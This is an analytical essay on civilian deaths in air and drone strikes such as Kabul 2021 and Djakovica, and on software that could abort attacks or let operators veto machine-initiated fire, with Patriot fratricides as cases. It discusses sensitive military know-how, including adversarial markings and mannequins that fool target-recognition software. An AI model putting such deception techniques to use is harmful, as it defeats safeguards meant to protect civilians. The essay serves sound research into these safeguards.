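Amnesty had already criticised the crew for continuing the attack after hitting the train. According to the World Socialist Web Site, it also complained that the committee never explained what difficulties it expected in gathering evidence. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting reported Del Ponte's reply that Amnesty might not have had all the information the committee had, and that prosecutors need evidence that can prove a case beyond reasonable doubt.

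Her last point is about winning a conviction, but the committee was deciding whether to start an investigation, and one purpose of an investigation is to find out what the crew saw and when. Whether the pilot or a weapons officer was guiding the bomb matters for judging the seven seconds, because a weapons officer in a two-seat aircraft can watch the screen while someone else flies. The committee said it did not matter, because either would have been busy with several tasks, including keeping the aircraft safe.

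### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 other people at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. They believed the driver was moving explosives for the Islamic State group. He was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker carrying his employer's laptop and containers of water. A Hellfire missile from a Reaper drone killed him and nine other people, seven of them children, in the courtyard of his home.

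The New York Times sued for the surveillance footage of the Kabul strike and obtained about 25 minutes of it. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) used the footage to reconstruct the last minutes in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*. Other timings come from Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike. ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle in Kabul* gives the length of time operators watched the courtyard. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report a separate warning from the CIA in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*.

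| Time before the explosion | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 or 5 minutes | Operators start watching the courtyard | Press report |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | A short figure in white appears beside a taller one in black | Released video |
| 70 seconds | A laser range finder appears briefly | Released video |
| About 30 seconds | Four adults and two children are visible | Said, who put this 9 seconds before launch |
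| About 21 seconds | The drone probably launches its missile | Inferred from a shudder in the video |
| Seconds | The CIA warns that civilians, possibly children, are present | Three unnamed sources |
| Just before | Someone opens the car's passenger door | Released video |

If the missile left the drone 21 seconds before the explosion, the short figure appeared about 129 seconds before launch. This agrees with Said's finding that a child was visible two minutes before launch.

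According to CBS News, Said told reporters that nobody on the strike team noticed the child at the time. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he called the child's presence "100 per cent not obvious" and said that people would have had to be looking for it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, lists as causes execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. It finds no violation of the law of war.

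Military records that the Times later obtained give examples of this bias. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that analysts thought a package was explosives partly because Ahmadi loaded it carefully, and saw his winding route as an attempt to avoid surveillance. They also decided that a man who opened and closed the gate was probably part of the plot. The Intercept (2021) quotes Said acknowledging that the Americans were following the wrong car. The next day, militants launched rockets at the airport from a white Toyota parked about 200 metres from where they had started following Ahmadi.

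A weapon that called off its attack if anyone was near the car would have spared the family, but the strike team would have had little reason to set such a rule. They had seen adults in the courtyard and thought at least one of them was an enemy. A child was harder to mistake for an enemy, and even a suspected child would probably have made the team look again.

General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said one cause was that analysts lacked the hours or days they would normally spend learning who a person is, according to Government Executive's *‘Horrible Mistake’* (2021). The team may have partly imposed this time pressure on itself. One witness told the military's investigators that intelligence received before the strike indicated that the airport attack had been delayed until the next day, but that the team worried about losing the car.

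Software that drew a box around the short figure could have helped by directing someone's attention to it. The software would not have needed to be fast, since an alert a minute late would still have left another minute before launch. But the footage was grainy and shot from overhead, which made heights hard to judge, so a detector might also have missed the child.

Within 20 minutes of the missile hitting, officials and members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Within three hours, a frame-by-frame review had found three dead children. A former US official, writing in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, calls Said's view of the missed children "remarkably generous" and asks why, after two decades of strikes that killed children, the team had nobody trained to look for them.

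No public record times the CIA's warning to the second, but Lillis and colleagues' sources said it came just after launch and seconds before impact. According to Khan, the Times confirmed that a CIA drone had detected children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The released military records mention a drone outside military control but don't describe what it detected.

A remote operator who had to act at least three seconds before impact would have had about 18 seconds after launch to divert the missile. A warning early in that period might have helped if it had gone straight to the crew and they had already picked a safe place in the crowded neighbourhood for the missile to land. But the CIA's analysts were not sitting with the strike team, and their message did not get through in time. Faster computers at either end would not have shortened the route the message had to take.

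### Suspending the attack at Djakovica

Two days after the train bombing, NATO suspended another attack while it was in progress. The ICTY committee reconstructed the times, although it was unsure how many aircraft took part and whether they attacked one convoy or two.

At about 10.30 an F-16 pilot saw dark green vehicles near a freshly burning house in Kosovo and took them for Serb forces. An F-16 bombed the first vehicle at about 11.10. At 12.16 the crew of another aircraft identified a large convoy as military, and they bombed it at 12.19. The first F-16 dropped three more bombs between 12.35 and 12.45. At about 12.40 someone pointed out that Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size, and at around 13.00 an order came to suspend the attacks until the target had been verified. The vehicles were carrying refugees, and between 70 and 75 people had died.

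About 20 minutes therefore passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to stop. Faster pilot reflexes would not have shortened that delay. The pilots had judged the vehicles with the naked eye from 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres). NATO later acknowledged that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, but maintained that they looked military to the naked eye. The aircraft's cameras had apparently recorded better evidence than the pilots were using.

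A more serious allegation is that a British Harrier pilot correctly warned that the convoy consisted only of tractors and civilians, and that controllers ordered the F-16 pilot to attack anyway. The committee found one source for this and no confirmation.

### People who appear after launch

Crews sometimes see a civilian clearly but cannot save them. On 5 April 2016, US aircraft bombed the Mosul home of a man who managed money for the Islamic State group. They first exploded a Hellfire missile above the roof to frighten a woman and her children into leaving. The woman left but then ran back inside, and the bomb probably killed her.

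The published accounts differ on when she ran back. According to *US Warplanes Adopt Israeli 'Knock on The Roof' Tactic* (2016), it was just as the aircraft released the bomb. Business Standard quotes Major General Peter Gersten, the officer who described the strike, as saying "post-weapons release", while Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that he also spoke of the final seconds before impact. If she turned back at the moment of release, the crew might have had most of the bomb's fall to divert it, provided it was a type they could redirect. If she turned back in the last two or three seconds, neither the crew nor a computer could have diverted it in time.

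Two years later, on 26 March 2018, a British Reaper fired at three Islamic State fighters in eastern Syria. The defence secretary told Parliament, in a statement that Airwars reproduces, that a civilian on a motorbike crossed into the strike area "at the last moment" and died. The ministry did not say how many seconds that meant. A motorbike at 50 kilometres an hour covers 60 metres in 4.3 seconds. That is less than the 5.45 seconds a remote operator needed in the earlier example and more than the 2.75 seconds a machine needed, so perhaps only a machine could have stopped this strike. But the motorbike may have been visible on the road for much longer, with nobody watching it.

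Brandon Bryant, a former drone operator who aimed the laser for a US Air Force crew, told Nicola Abé of Der Spiegel in 2012 about a strike on a mud house in Afghanistan. He said he saw nobody seven seconds before impact, when he could still have diverted the missile, but a child came round the corner with about three seconds left. Bryant and his pilot thought they had seen a child, but someone watching the video elsewhere told them by text message that it was a dog.

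Three seconds would have been too short for Bryant to call off the strike and barely enough for a computer on the missile to do so. But this is one man's memory of a disturbing event, told years later, and people are poor at recalling how long such events lasted. Without the video, nobody can check the timing or whether he saw a child. By his account, three people watched the same figure and could not agree on whether it was human, which suggests that a detector would also have had difficulty identifying it.

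### Diverting the weapon or holding fire

Crews have diverted weapons in flight, as Schmitt and King report, and the Israeli military has released videos from Gaza that it says show pilots steering missiles away from civilians. The videos show that diversion is possible, but because the military chose which ones to release, they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

Official British accounts describe crews who looked for civilians before deciding whether to fire. In July 2018 a Reaper crew watched a line of vehicles in eastern Syria until they could identify it as a refugee convoy, according to the Ministry of Defence's log, *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria*. Airwars' *UK MoD for May 9, 2017* (2017) reproduces the ministry's account of a Reaper crew who came upon a public execution in the Syrian town of Abu Kamal. The crowd was too large for them to fire at the executioners, so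 they hit a sentry on a nearby roof. The fighters fled and the execution stopped.

In a strike near Sarmada, in north-western Syria, on 10 June 2025, a Reaper crew followed a man on a motorcycle and "waited until the area was clear of civilians", according to the UK Defence Journal. The ministry itself said that the crew checked for signs of civilians nearby before firing, in a statement reprinted in Caithness Business' *UK Still Fighting In Syria and Iraq* (2025). Waiting would mean that the crew held back until civilians had left, whereas a check could have taken a few seconds and found nobody. The ministry gave no times, so the strike can't confidently be counted as a delayed attack.

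None of these three crews had to divert a missile in flight, so the couple of seconds a computer saves in calling off an attack would hardly have mattered.

### Delay or misperception

In the strikes where a faster machine might have saved someone, a person or vehicle moved into a small area that was empty when the crew released the weapon. This happened with the first bomb at Grdelica and the motorbike in Syria, and may have happened with the woman in Mosul. The target itself was never in question, so the machine would only have had to detect something moving towards it.

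In Kabul and at Djakovica, by contrast, the crews had been watching the people who died, or people beside them, for minutes or hours. The Americans misidentified these people, and a computer working from the same mistaken premise could have produced the same misidentification sooner. These two strikes killed more people than the other cases combined, if the committee's count for the train is right. Better-informed analysts, or a colleague assigned to argue that Ahmadi was innocent, would have been more likely to prevent them than a faster abort mechanism.

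These strikes are too few and too unrepresentative for estimating how common each cause is. When a crew steers a missile into an empty field, there are usually no casualties to investigate and no relatives asking for an explanation, so successful aborts rarely become public and most of the known cases are failures.

The military also has an interest in how those failures are explained. The New York Times studied the Pentagon's records of civilian casualties and found that in the rare cases where the military publicly admitted failings, it tended to present them as unavoidable. Saying that a person appeared at the last moment makes a failure look unavoidable. Clark said "less than a second", but outsiders who checked the speed of the tape found that it was about seven seconds. Other claims of this kind might change as much if the video were public.

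Armed forces' first reports also leave out a lot. Drone Wars UK's *UK drone strike kills civilian in Syria admits MoD* (2018) points out that Britain initially reported only that the missile in the March 2018 strike had destroyed a vehicle and the terrorists in it. Four weeks later the Ministry of Defence admitted the motorcyclist's death, the first civilian death it had accepted after more than 1,600 strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to BBC News' *Syria war*. A source in the US-led coalition thought a British strike in Mosul in January 2017 had "almost certainly" killed two civilians, but the ministry told Airwars that the dead were probably fighters.

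Armed forces could settle much of this by publishing how many weapons their crews tried to divert, how many seconds before impact the crews gave each command, and whether each attempt worked. They probably have most of the data already, because drone video is time-stamped.

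## Weapons that call off their own attacks

The crews at Grdelica and in Kabul failed to notice people who were already on their screens. Software aboard the weapon might have detected some of them. Several writers have proposed letting weapons stop attacks that people have ordered. People would still choose the target and decide to fire. If the weapon stopped an attack by mistake, the result would usually be only a missed target.

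### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known check of this kind is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", although he designed it for a robot that also picks its own targets. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech built a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after James Watt's governor, which stops a steam engine from running too fast.

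The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then compares these with two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war and cover things like hospitals and cultural property. Obligations come from the mission's orders, such as an order for the aircraft to attack enemy convoys. An attack can go ahead only if the software has identified the target with enough confidence, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

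The governor next looks for a way to carry out the attack with less damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and calculates the harm from each possible release point. If every point would cause too much harm, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon is acceptable. People set the limits beforehand in a table that rates the target's importance from 1 to 5 and gives the civilian harm allowed at each rating, from none at 1 to a high level at 5.

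Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on simulated drone missions. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property under the rules. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It accepted one from which a 500-pound bomb might kill the people in the taxi, because the table allowed a little civilian harm for a target of that importance.

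These demonstrations tested the logic but not the sensors. Arkin's team assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately, and they made up the figures for each weapon's blast. The governor repeats its check whenever the robot proposes to fire, so it could stop a second shot but has no effect on a bomb that is already falling.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he got little or no feedback after handing in the project and did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use it. He told Weng in an interview that he later adapted the idea for health care, with an "intervening" governor for a robot that helps a patient and a caregiver get along.

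### Minimally-just weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018), two researchers in Australia, proposed a narrower "minimally-just" weapon. It has only a short, fixed list of things it must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. Galliott and Scholz think software that reasons about everything the law permits, including proportionality, is likely to make fatal errors.

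People would choose the target in the usual way. As the weapon approached, its software would check the area around the target. If it detected something on the list that the planners had not expected, it would abandon the strike and record why. The weapon would carry on if the planners already knew about the object, for example a red cross on the roof, and had decided that the attack was lawful anyway.

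Galliott and Scholz say such weapons might prevent incidents like a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. But their list of what a weapon should recognise might not have stopped the bomb at Grdelica, because a passenger train carries no red cross. It also would not protect the woman beside the truck, who has nothing to surrender. Protecting her would require the broader rule of breaking off for anyone within 50 metres, which would stop many more attacks.

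Their article presents a conceptual model and reports no tests. It calls for testing to begin, so that a standard for such weapons could become part of the legal reviews that Article 36 requires.

Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that machines can recognise surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which views these weapons more favourably, describes the objection that machines cannot pick up the subtle cues that separate someone giving up from someone still fighting. This is a serious problem for a machine that selects its own targets, but it matters less for a minimally-just weapon, because a person whose raised hands it fails to recognise is no worse off than under an ordinary missile, which cannot recognise surrender either.

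Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, go further, arguing that deciding when to stop is a moral decision and that a machine can run any number of checks but cannot hesitate. Galliott and Scholz could answer that the people who write the list hesitate in advance. That works for a red cross, but Human Rights Watch's *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016) points out that attackers also have to judge proportionality during an attack, including whether to stop it. A fixed list covers only what its writers foresaw, so the crew would still have to judge everything else.

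### Timers and no-fire zones

Simpler devices that make a weapon harmless have been in service for decades. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a US government paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2018, describes several of them. Some mines destroy or deactivate themselves once they have served their purpose, a feature mentioned in treaties on mines. Anti-aircraft guns often fire shells that blow up after a set time, so those that miss do not fall on people below. US Army engineers have also worked on machine-gun bullets that fall apart after a certain distance.

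None of these devices detects people. A timer protects people who arrive later or who live under the path of a stray shell, but it can't protect someone who walks up to a targeted truck while a bomb is falling. The paper also mentions a gun mount with programmable no-fire zones. These would protect a school if the crew had entered its position, but not children who had left the zone to walk home.

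Pentagon policy comes closer to an automatic abort. Under it, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon should complete its attack within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it should end the attack or get a person's input before continuing. But it does this because time has run out, not because a civilian has appeared.

The paper treats detecting civilians as a separate task for software that searches drone video and shows commanders who is there. In Kabul, such software might have helped more than an abort function. The paper does not describe a weapon that recognises civilians and aborts by itself.

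The US government chose its examples to argue against a ban, and it ended by urging other states to encourage such technology instead of stigmatising it. Two years later, in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), it proposed that the Geneva talks list self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms among the ways to protect civilians. A speaker from CNAS, a Washington think tank, had made a related argument in *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), pointing to self-driving cars that avoid pedestrians and warning against basing a ban on the technology of the day.

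### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

US fighter aircraft already have a system that overrides a pilot who reacts too slowly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, usually because the pilot has lost consciousness or no longer knows which way is up, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

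Engineers began work on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 1984, and the US Air Force started using it on F-16s in 2014. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A Pentagon analysis found that the warnings had not reduced the rate at which fighters crashed into the ground, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots often switched the warnings off because so many were unnecessary.

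To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The limit was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground, and pilots considered the system a nuisance if it acted earlier.

By coincidence, 1.5 seconds is also about how long a surprised driver takes to brake. A warning given that late would leave a surprised pilot no time to spare, and an earlier one would often be unnecessary. A computer can wait until then because it responds almost at once.

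A weapon could use its speed in the same way. In the earlier example, the weapon needed 2.45 seconds to turn 60 metres aside. If its detector picked up a possible person ten seconds before impact, the computer could keep checking for about seven seconds before it had to abort. By then, if the weapon flew at a steady speed, the person would appear about four times as tall in the image. This extra time to check would reduce both missed people and false alarms, and it may be much of the value of a fast machine. The designer would have to leave some margin in case the weapon turned more slowly than expected.

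Auto GCAS has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both organisations helped develop the system and have reason to advertise it, but the FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions, also reports that F-16s had no crashes of the kind Auto GCAS is designed to prevent in the eight years after its introduction. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

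The comparison with Auto GCAS is limited because terrain is fixed, mapped and undisguised, unlike people. Auto GCAS also saves the same person who puts up with its mistakes, whereas an automatic abort would save strangers but disrupt the crew's mission.

The designers of Auto GCAS also ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then avoid the ground. In doubtful cases the system does nothing and the pilot keeps flying. A weapon that did nothing in doubtful cases would hit the target, so its designers would have to decide again what it should do. The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, which favours breaking off the attack.

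### Right and wrong aborts in 1,000 strikes

Even a good detector would stop many attacks unnecessarily, because civilians appear late in only a small share of strikes. Suppose they do so in 50 of 1,000 strikes, and the detector catches 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950. It would correctly stop 45 strikes, miss 5, and wrongly stop 95. Only 32% of its 140 aborts would be correct.

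The general formula is

share of aborts that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of strikes in which civilians appear late, D is the share of those cases that the detector catches, and F is the share of other strikes in which it raises a false alarm. The table changes the assumptions.

| Assumptions, per 1,000 strikes | Right aborts | Wrong aborts | Missed | Share of aborts that are right |
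|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians in 50, D = 90%, F = 10% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| False alarms cut to 1% | 45 | about 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Civilians in only 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| A stricter detector (D = 70%, F = 2%) | 35 | 19 | 15 | 65% |

In the first row, 5 strikes go ahead with civilians present, compared with 50 if the weapons had lacked the function and the crew had noticed nothing. Someone who values civilian lives highly could reasonably accept about two wasted missiles for each strike rightly stopped.

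A commander sees one attack in seven fail, usually for no reason. Some of the 45 correct aborts may also look like failures, because the law would have allowed the attack to continue if the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

The harm from a wrong abort depends on the weapon and the target. A loitering munition can circle and try again, so the attack may be delayed by only a few minutes. A bomb can't be reused after an abort, and a target such as a truck may drive away before another strike. If the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, a wrong abort could lead to more civilian deaths than a correct one prevents.

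### Why commanders might switch it off

Auto GCAS had to overcome this problem before pilots would use it. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of US Air Force slides, it met "fierce resistance" from pilots even though it could save their lives. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms contributed most to their trust. Pilots can switch the system off. In a study for the US aviation regulator, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, 2024) report that private pilots also often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too easily.

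Pilots resisted a system that protects their own lives, so commanders would probably be less patient with one that protects strangers. A stricter detector could then save more civilians than a sensitive one. In the table, the stricter detector rightly stops 35 strikes and the sensitive one stops 45. But if commanders switched the sensitive one off in more than about 22% of strikes, it would rightly stop fewer than 35, assuming civilians were as likely to appear in those strikes as in others.

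Designers could make the detector sensitive on a loitering munition, where a wrong abort does little harm, and require stronger evidence before aborting on a bomb. They could also copy the pair of arrows that test pilots liked in Auto GCAS, which move together on the pilot's display as the system gets closer to taking over. If a crew could see that the detector was reacting to an empty doorway, they would at least know why the attack had failed.

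### Deception, complacency and stray weapons

An enemy who knew what makes a weapon call off an attack could try to make it do so. Soldiers might paint a red cross on an ammunition store or put mannequins beside a radar. Galliott and Scholz call such misuse of the red cross perfidy, the abuse of legal protection to deceive an enemy, and reply that attackers could expose it by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The attackers' planners could then treat that symbol as expected, and the next weapon would ignore it.

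That reply is fairly convincing for symbols, which are distinctive and backed by an organisation. It is less convincing for a rule that protects anyone near the target, because nobody keeps a record of which pedestrians are real. If an enemy could make every missile call off its attack by placing a mannequin near the target, armed forces would soon stop using the function. An enemy might also keep real civilians close to military targets, which would put those civilians in more danger.

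Attackers can also fool the software in subtler ways. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on a stop sign, and image software classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign every time. Another team repeated the test with software that first has to find the sign in the scene, and this software recognised the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that such tricks are hard to make work from every angle and distance, but they admit that this needs more research. They want developers to publish the code and images so that others can find the flaws, although an enemy could study the same material.

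If someone tricks the software into missing a real red cross on a hospital, the weapon behaves as it would have without the function, so the hospital is in no more danger than before unless the crew have come to rely on the function.

Crews might well watch less closely if the weapon can call off its own attack. Lyons and colleagues warn that a fighter pilot who trusts Auto GCAS too much could fly more recklessly, though they did not observe this. For a weapon, the effect would depend on how good the detector is. Suppose an attentive operator working alone would catch 30 of 50 late appearances by civilians and miss 20. If a detector catches 90% of appearances, independently of the operator, the two together miss only 2. Even if the operator stops watching altogether, the detector misses 5, far fewer than the attentive operator would miss alone.

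With a poor detector the result is reversed. The best of the small detectors in the blurred sea video found 37% of the people. An attentive operator and a detector that good would together miss about 13 of the 50 people. But if the operator relaxed and caught only 10 instead of 30, the two would miss about 25, more than the 20 the attentive operator missed alone. In practice the figures would be worse, because darkness and smoke hinder both people and cameras.

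Commanders could become complacent too, and approve a strike on a busy street, trusting the missile to break off if anyone comes too close. US doctrine already forbids staff to present a mid-flight diversion as a way to reduce civilian harm when they seek approval for a strike. The same rule would make sense for automatic aborts.

An abort can also hurt someone. Galliott and Scholz have the weapon switch to a "failsafe" but don't specify what that is, and a live missile will still land somewhere. LeClair and colleagues note that every aircraft safety system has some chance of causing harm. In the first row of the table, the function diverts 140 weapons and spares civilians in 45 strikes. If one diversion in 50 hit a bystander, there would be about three such accidents, far fewer than the 45 strikes. The function would do as much harm as good only if about one diversion in three hit someone,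 assuming each accident was as bad as one of those 45 strikes would have been. When civilians appear in only 10 strikes out of 1,000, that limit falls to one in twelve, and the accident rate over a crowded town could exceed it.

### Whether the law requires an automatic abort

If a weapon has a working automatic abort, a lawyer could argue that the attacker must use it. Besides the duty to cancel or suspend attacks, Article 57 includes a duty to take all feasible precautions when choosing the means and methods of attack. Few precautions are more feasible than leaving on a function the weapon already has. On this argument, a commander who switches off the abort for convenience and then kills civilians it would have detected has failed to take a feasible precaution.

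The argument against such a duty is that feasibility also depends on military considerations. If nearly all of the last ten aborts were false alarms, a commander could reasonably judge that the function would let an important target escape. The commander could also argue that an attentive crew was a better safeguard, or that a diverted missile would have nowhere safe to land. Article 57 does not require any particular device.

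It is harder to argue that states must buy or develop the function. Lawyers have debated a similar question about guided bombs, and the common view is that the law doesn't oblige a state to own them, although an attacker who has one available may have to use it if it would spare civilians with little loss of military advantage. Article 36 doesn't create this duty either, since reviewers don't consider whether someone could have built a safer weapon. Galliott and Scholz call their proposal a moral imperative and suggest it as a recommended standard, which would be unnecessary if the law already required it. The US government presented its examples as benefits for states to encourage and did not suggest that anyone had a duty to adopt them.

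A strict duty could also discourage states from fitting the function, because a force without it could never break the law by switching it off. Armed forces bought drone cameras and guided bombs despite a similar disincentive because they were useful in other ways. An automatic abort has fewer other uses, so a strict duty is more likely to deter states from fitting it.

The case for a duty is therefore strongest when the function is already on board, has a known and low rate of false alarms, and belongs to a weapon that can attack again. An operator who overrode an alarm from such a weapon would also find it hard to claim that no civilian had been apparent, because the weapon would have logged the detection. Under the less favourable assumptions of the first example, an alarm raises the chance that a civilian is present from 5% to 32%. That alone may not make the civilian "apparent", but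 a reasonable attacker would probably look again if there were time.

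## Whether a person can veto an attack made at machine speed

An automatic abort lets a machine stop an attack that people have ordered. In defensive guns and missile batteries, the machine often starts the attack and a person can veto it. The veto window, the time left to stop the attack after the machine signals it, lasts only a few seconds in some systems. But a longer window helps only if the person has some reason to doubt the machine. In the two best-known failures of the US Patriot missile system, the operators' lack of such a reason seems to have mattered more than their lack of time.

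### How a supervised weapon fires

The Phalanx gun on a warship searches with its own radar, tracks whatever it finds and checks whether the object's speed and course match those of an incoming missile. If they do, the operator's console shows that the gun is about to engage. In automatic mode, the gun then fires unless the operator orders it to hold.

The length of the veto window before the first shot is roughly

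veto window = (distance at announcement − distance at firing) / speed of the target

Suppose the gun alerts its operator to a target 4 kilometres away and opens fire at 1.5 kilometres. The operator can veto the attack while the missile covers the 2.5 kilometres in between, which takes about 8.3 seconds at 300 metres a second and about 3.6 seconds at 700. Singer's figure for the land-based version, half a second, is much shorter than either. The operator can still order a ceasefire after firing starts, but a modern Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second, so a half-second delay means nearly 40 more rounds.

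The Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes the operator can also abort the missile in flight, so a veto is still possible for some time after launch.

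Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft are common, and Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped the difference. He also complains that the automatic mode is close to all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the system does.

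### What silence means

A weapon that needs approval for each attack does not fire if the operator does nothing. If the operator has only a veto, the weapon fires whether they stay silent because they agree with the machine, are still reading the screen, or are dealing with another target.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let *q* be the share of alarms on which the operator reaches a decision in time, and *r* the share of mistaken targets that the operator recognises as mistakes when there is time. The weapon then attacks these shares of mistaken targets:

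with approval: q(1 − r)

with a veto: 1 − qr

The table applies the formulas to 100 friendly aircraft that the machine has mistaken for missiles, and adds 100 real missiles. It assumes that an operator who has time to decide recognises 80% of the mistakes (except in the last row) and wants to fire at 90% of the real missiles.

| Operator | Rule | Friendly aircraft attacked | Real missiles attacked |
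|---|---|---|---|
| Decides in time for half the alarms | Approval | 10 | 45 |
| Decides in time for half the alarms | Veto | 60 | 95 |
| Always decides in time | Either | 20 | 90 |
| Always decides in time but recognises only 20% of mistakes | Either | 80 | 90 |

Requiring approval and allowing a veto give the same results when the operator always has time to decide. When time runs out, requiring approval leaves more than half of the real missiles unopposed, while allowing a veto lets the weapon fire on most of the friendly aircraft. A captain whose ship could sink after a single hit has good reason to choose the veto, but a commander attacking a parked truck has much less reason, because waiting a minute to attack it rarely leads to deaths.

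Psychologists worry about the case in the last row. An operator who nearly always trusts the machine will let it attack most of the friendly aircraft under either rule, and extra time doesn't help.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

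A symbol on the battery's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at the crew. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered the many types available around the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

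The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic query, known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning to the aircrew. An unencrypted backup mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

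According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is 40 times as long as a surprised driver takes to brake, so slow reflexes cannot explain the mistake. Everything on the screen supported the machine's classification. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

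If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without the crew having to identify it themselves. The inquiry did not say how long they would have had to wait. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

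### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

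The commanders had in effect added an approval step, but the man who gave approval did not realise he was doing so. Hawley thinks the man either did not know that "ready" would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. An approval rule protects people only if the person at the controls knows which action counts as approval.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, also declined to blame the operators, according to a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database.

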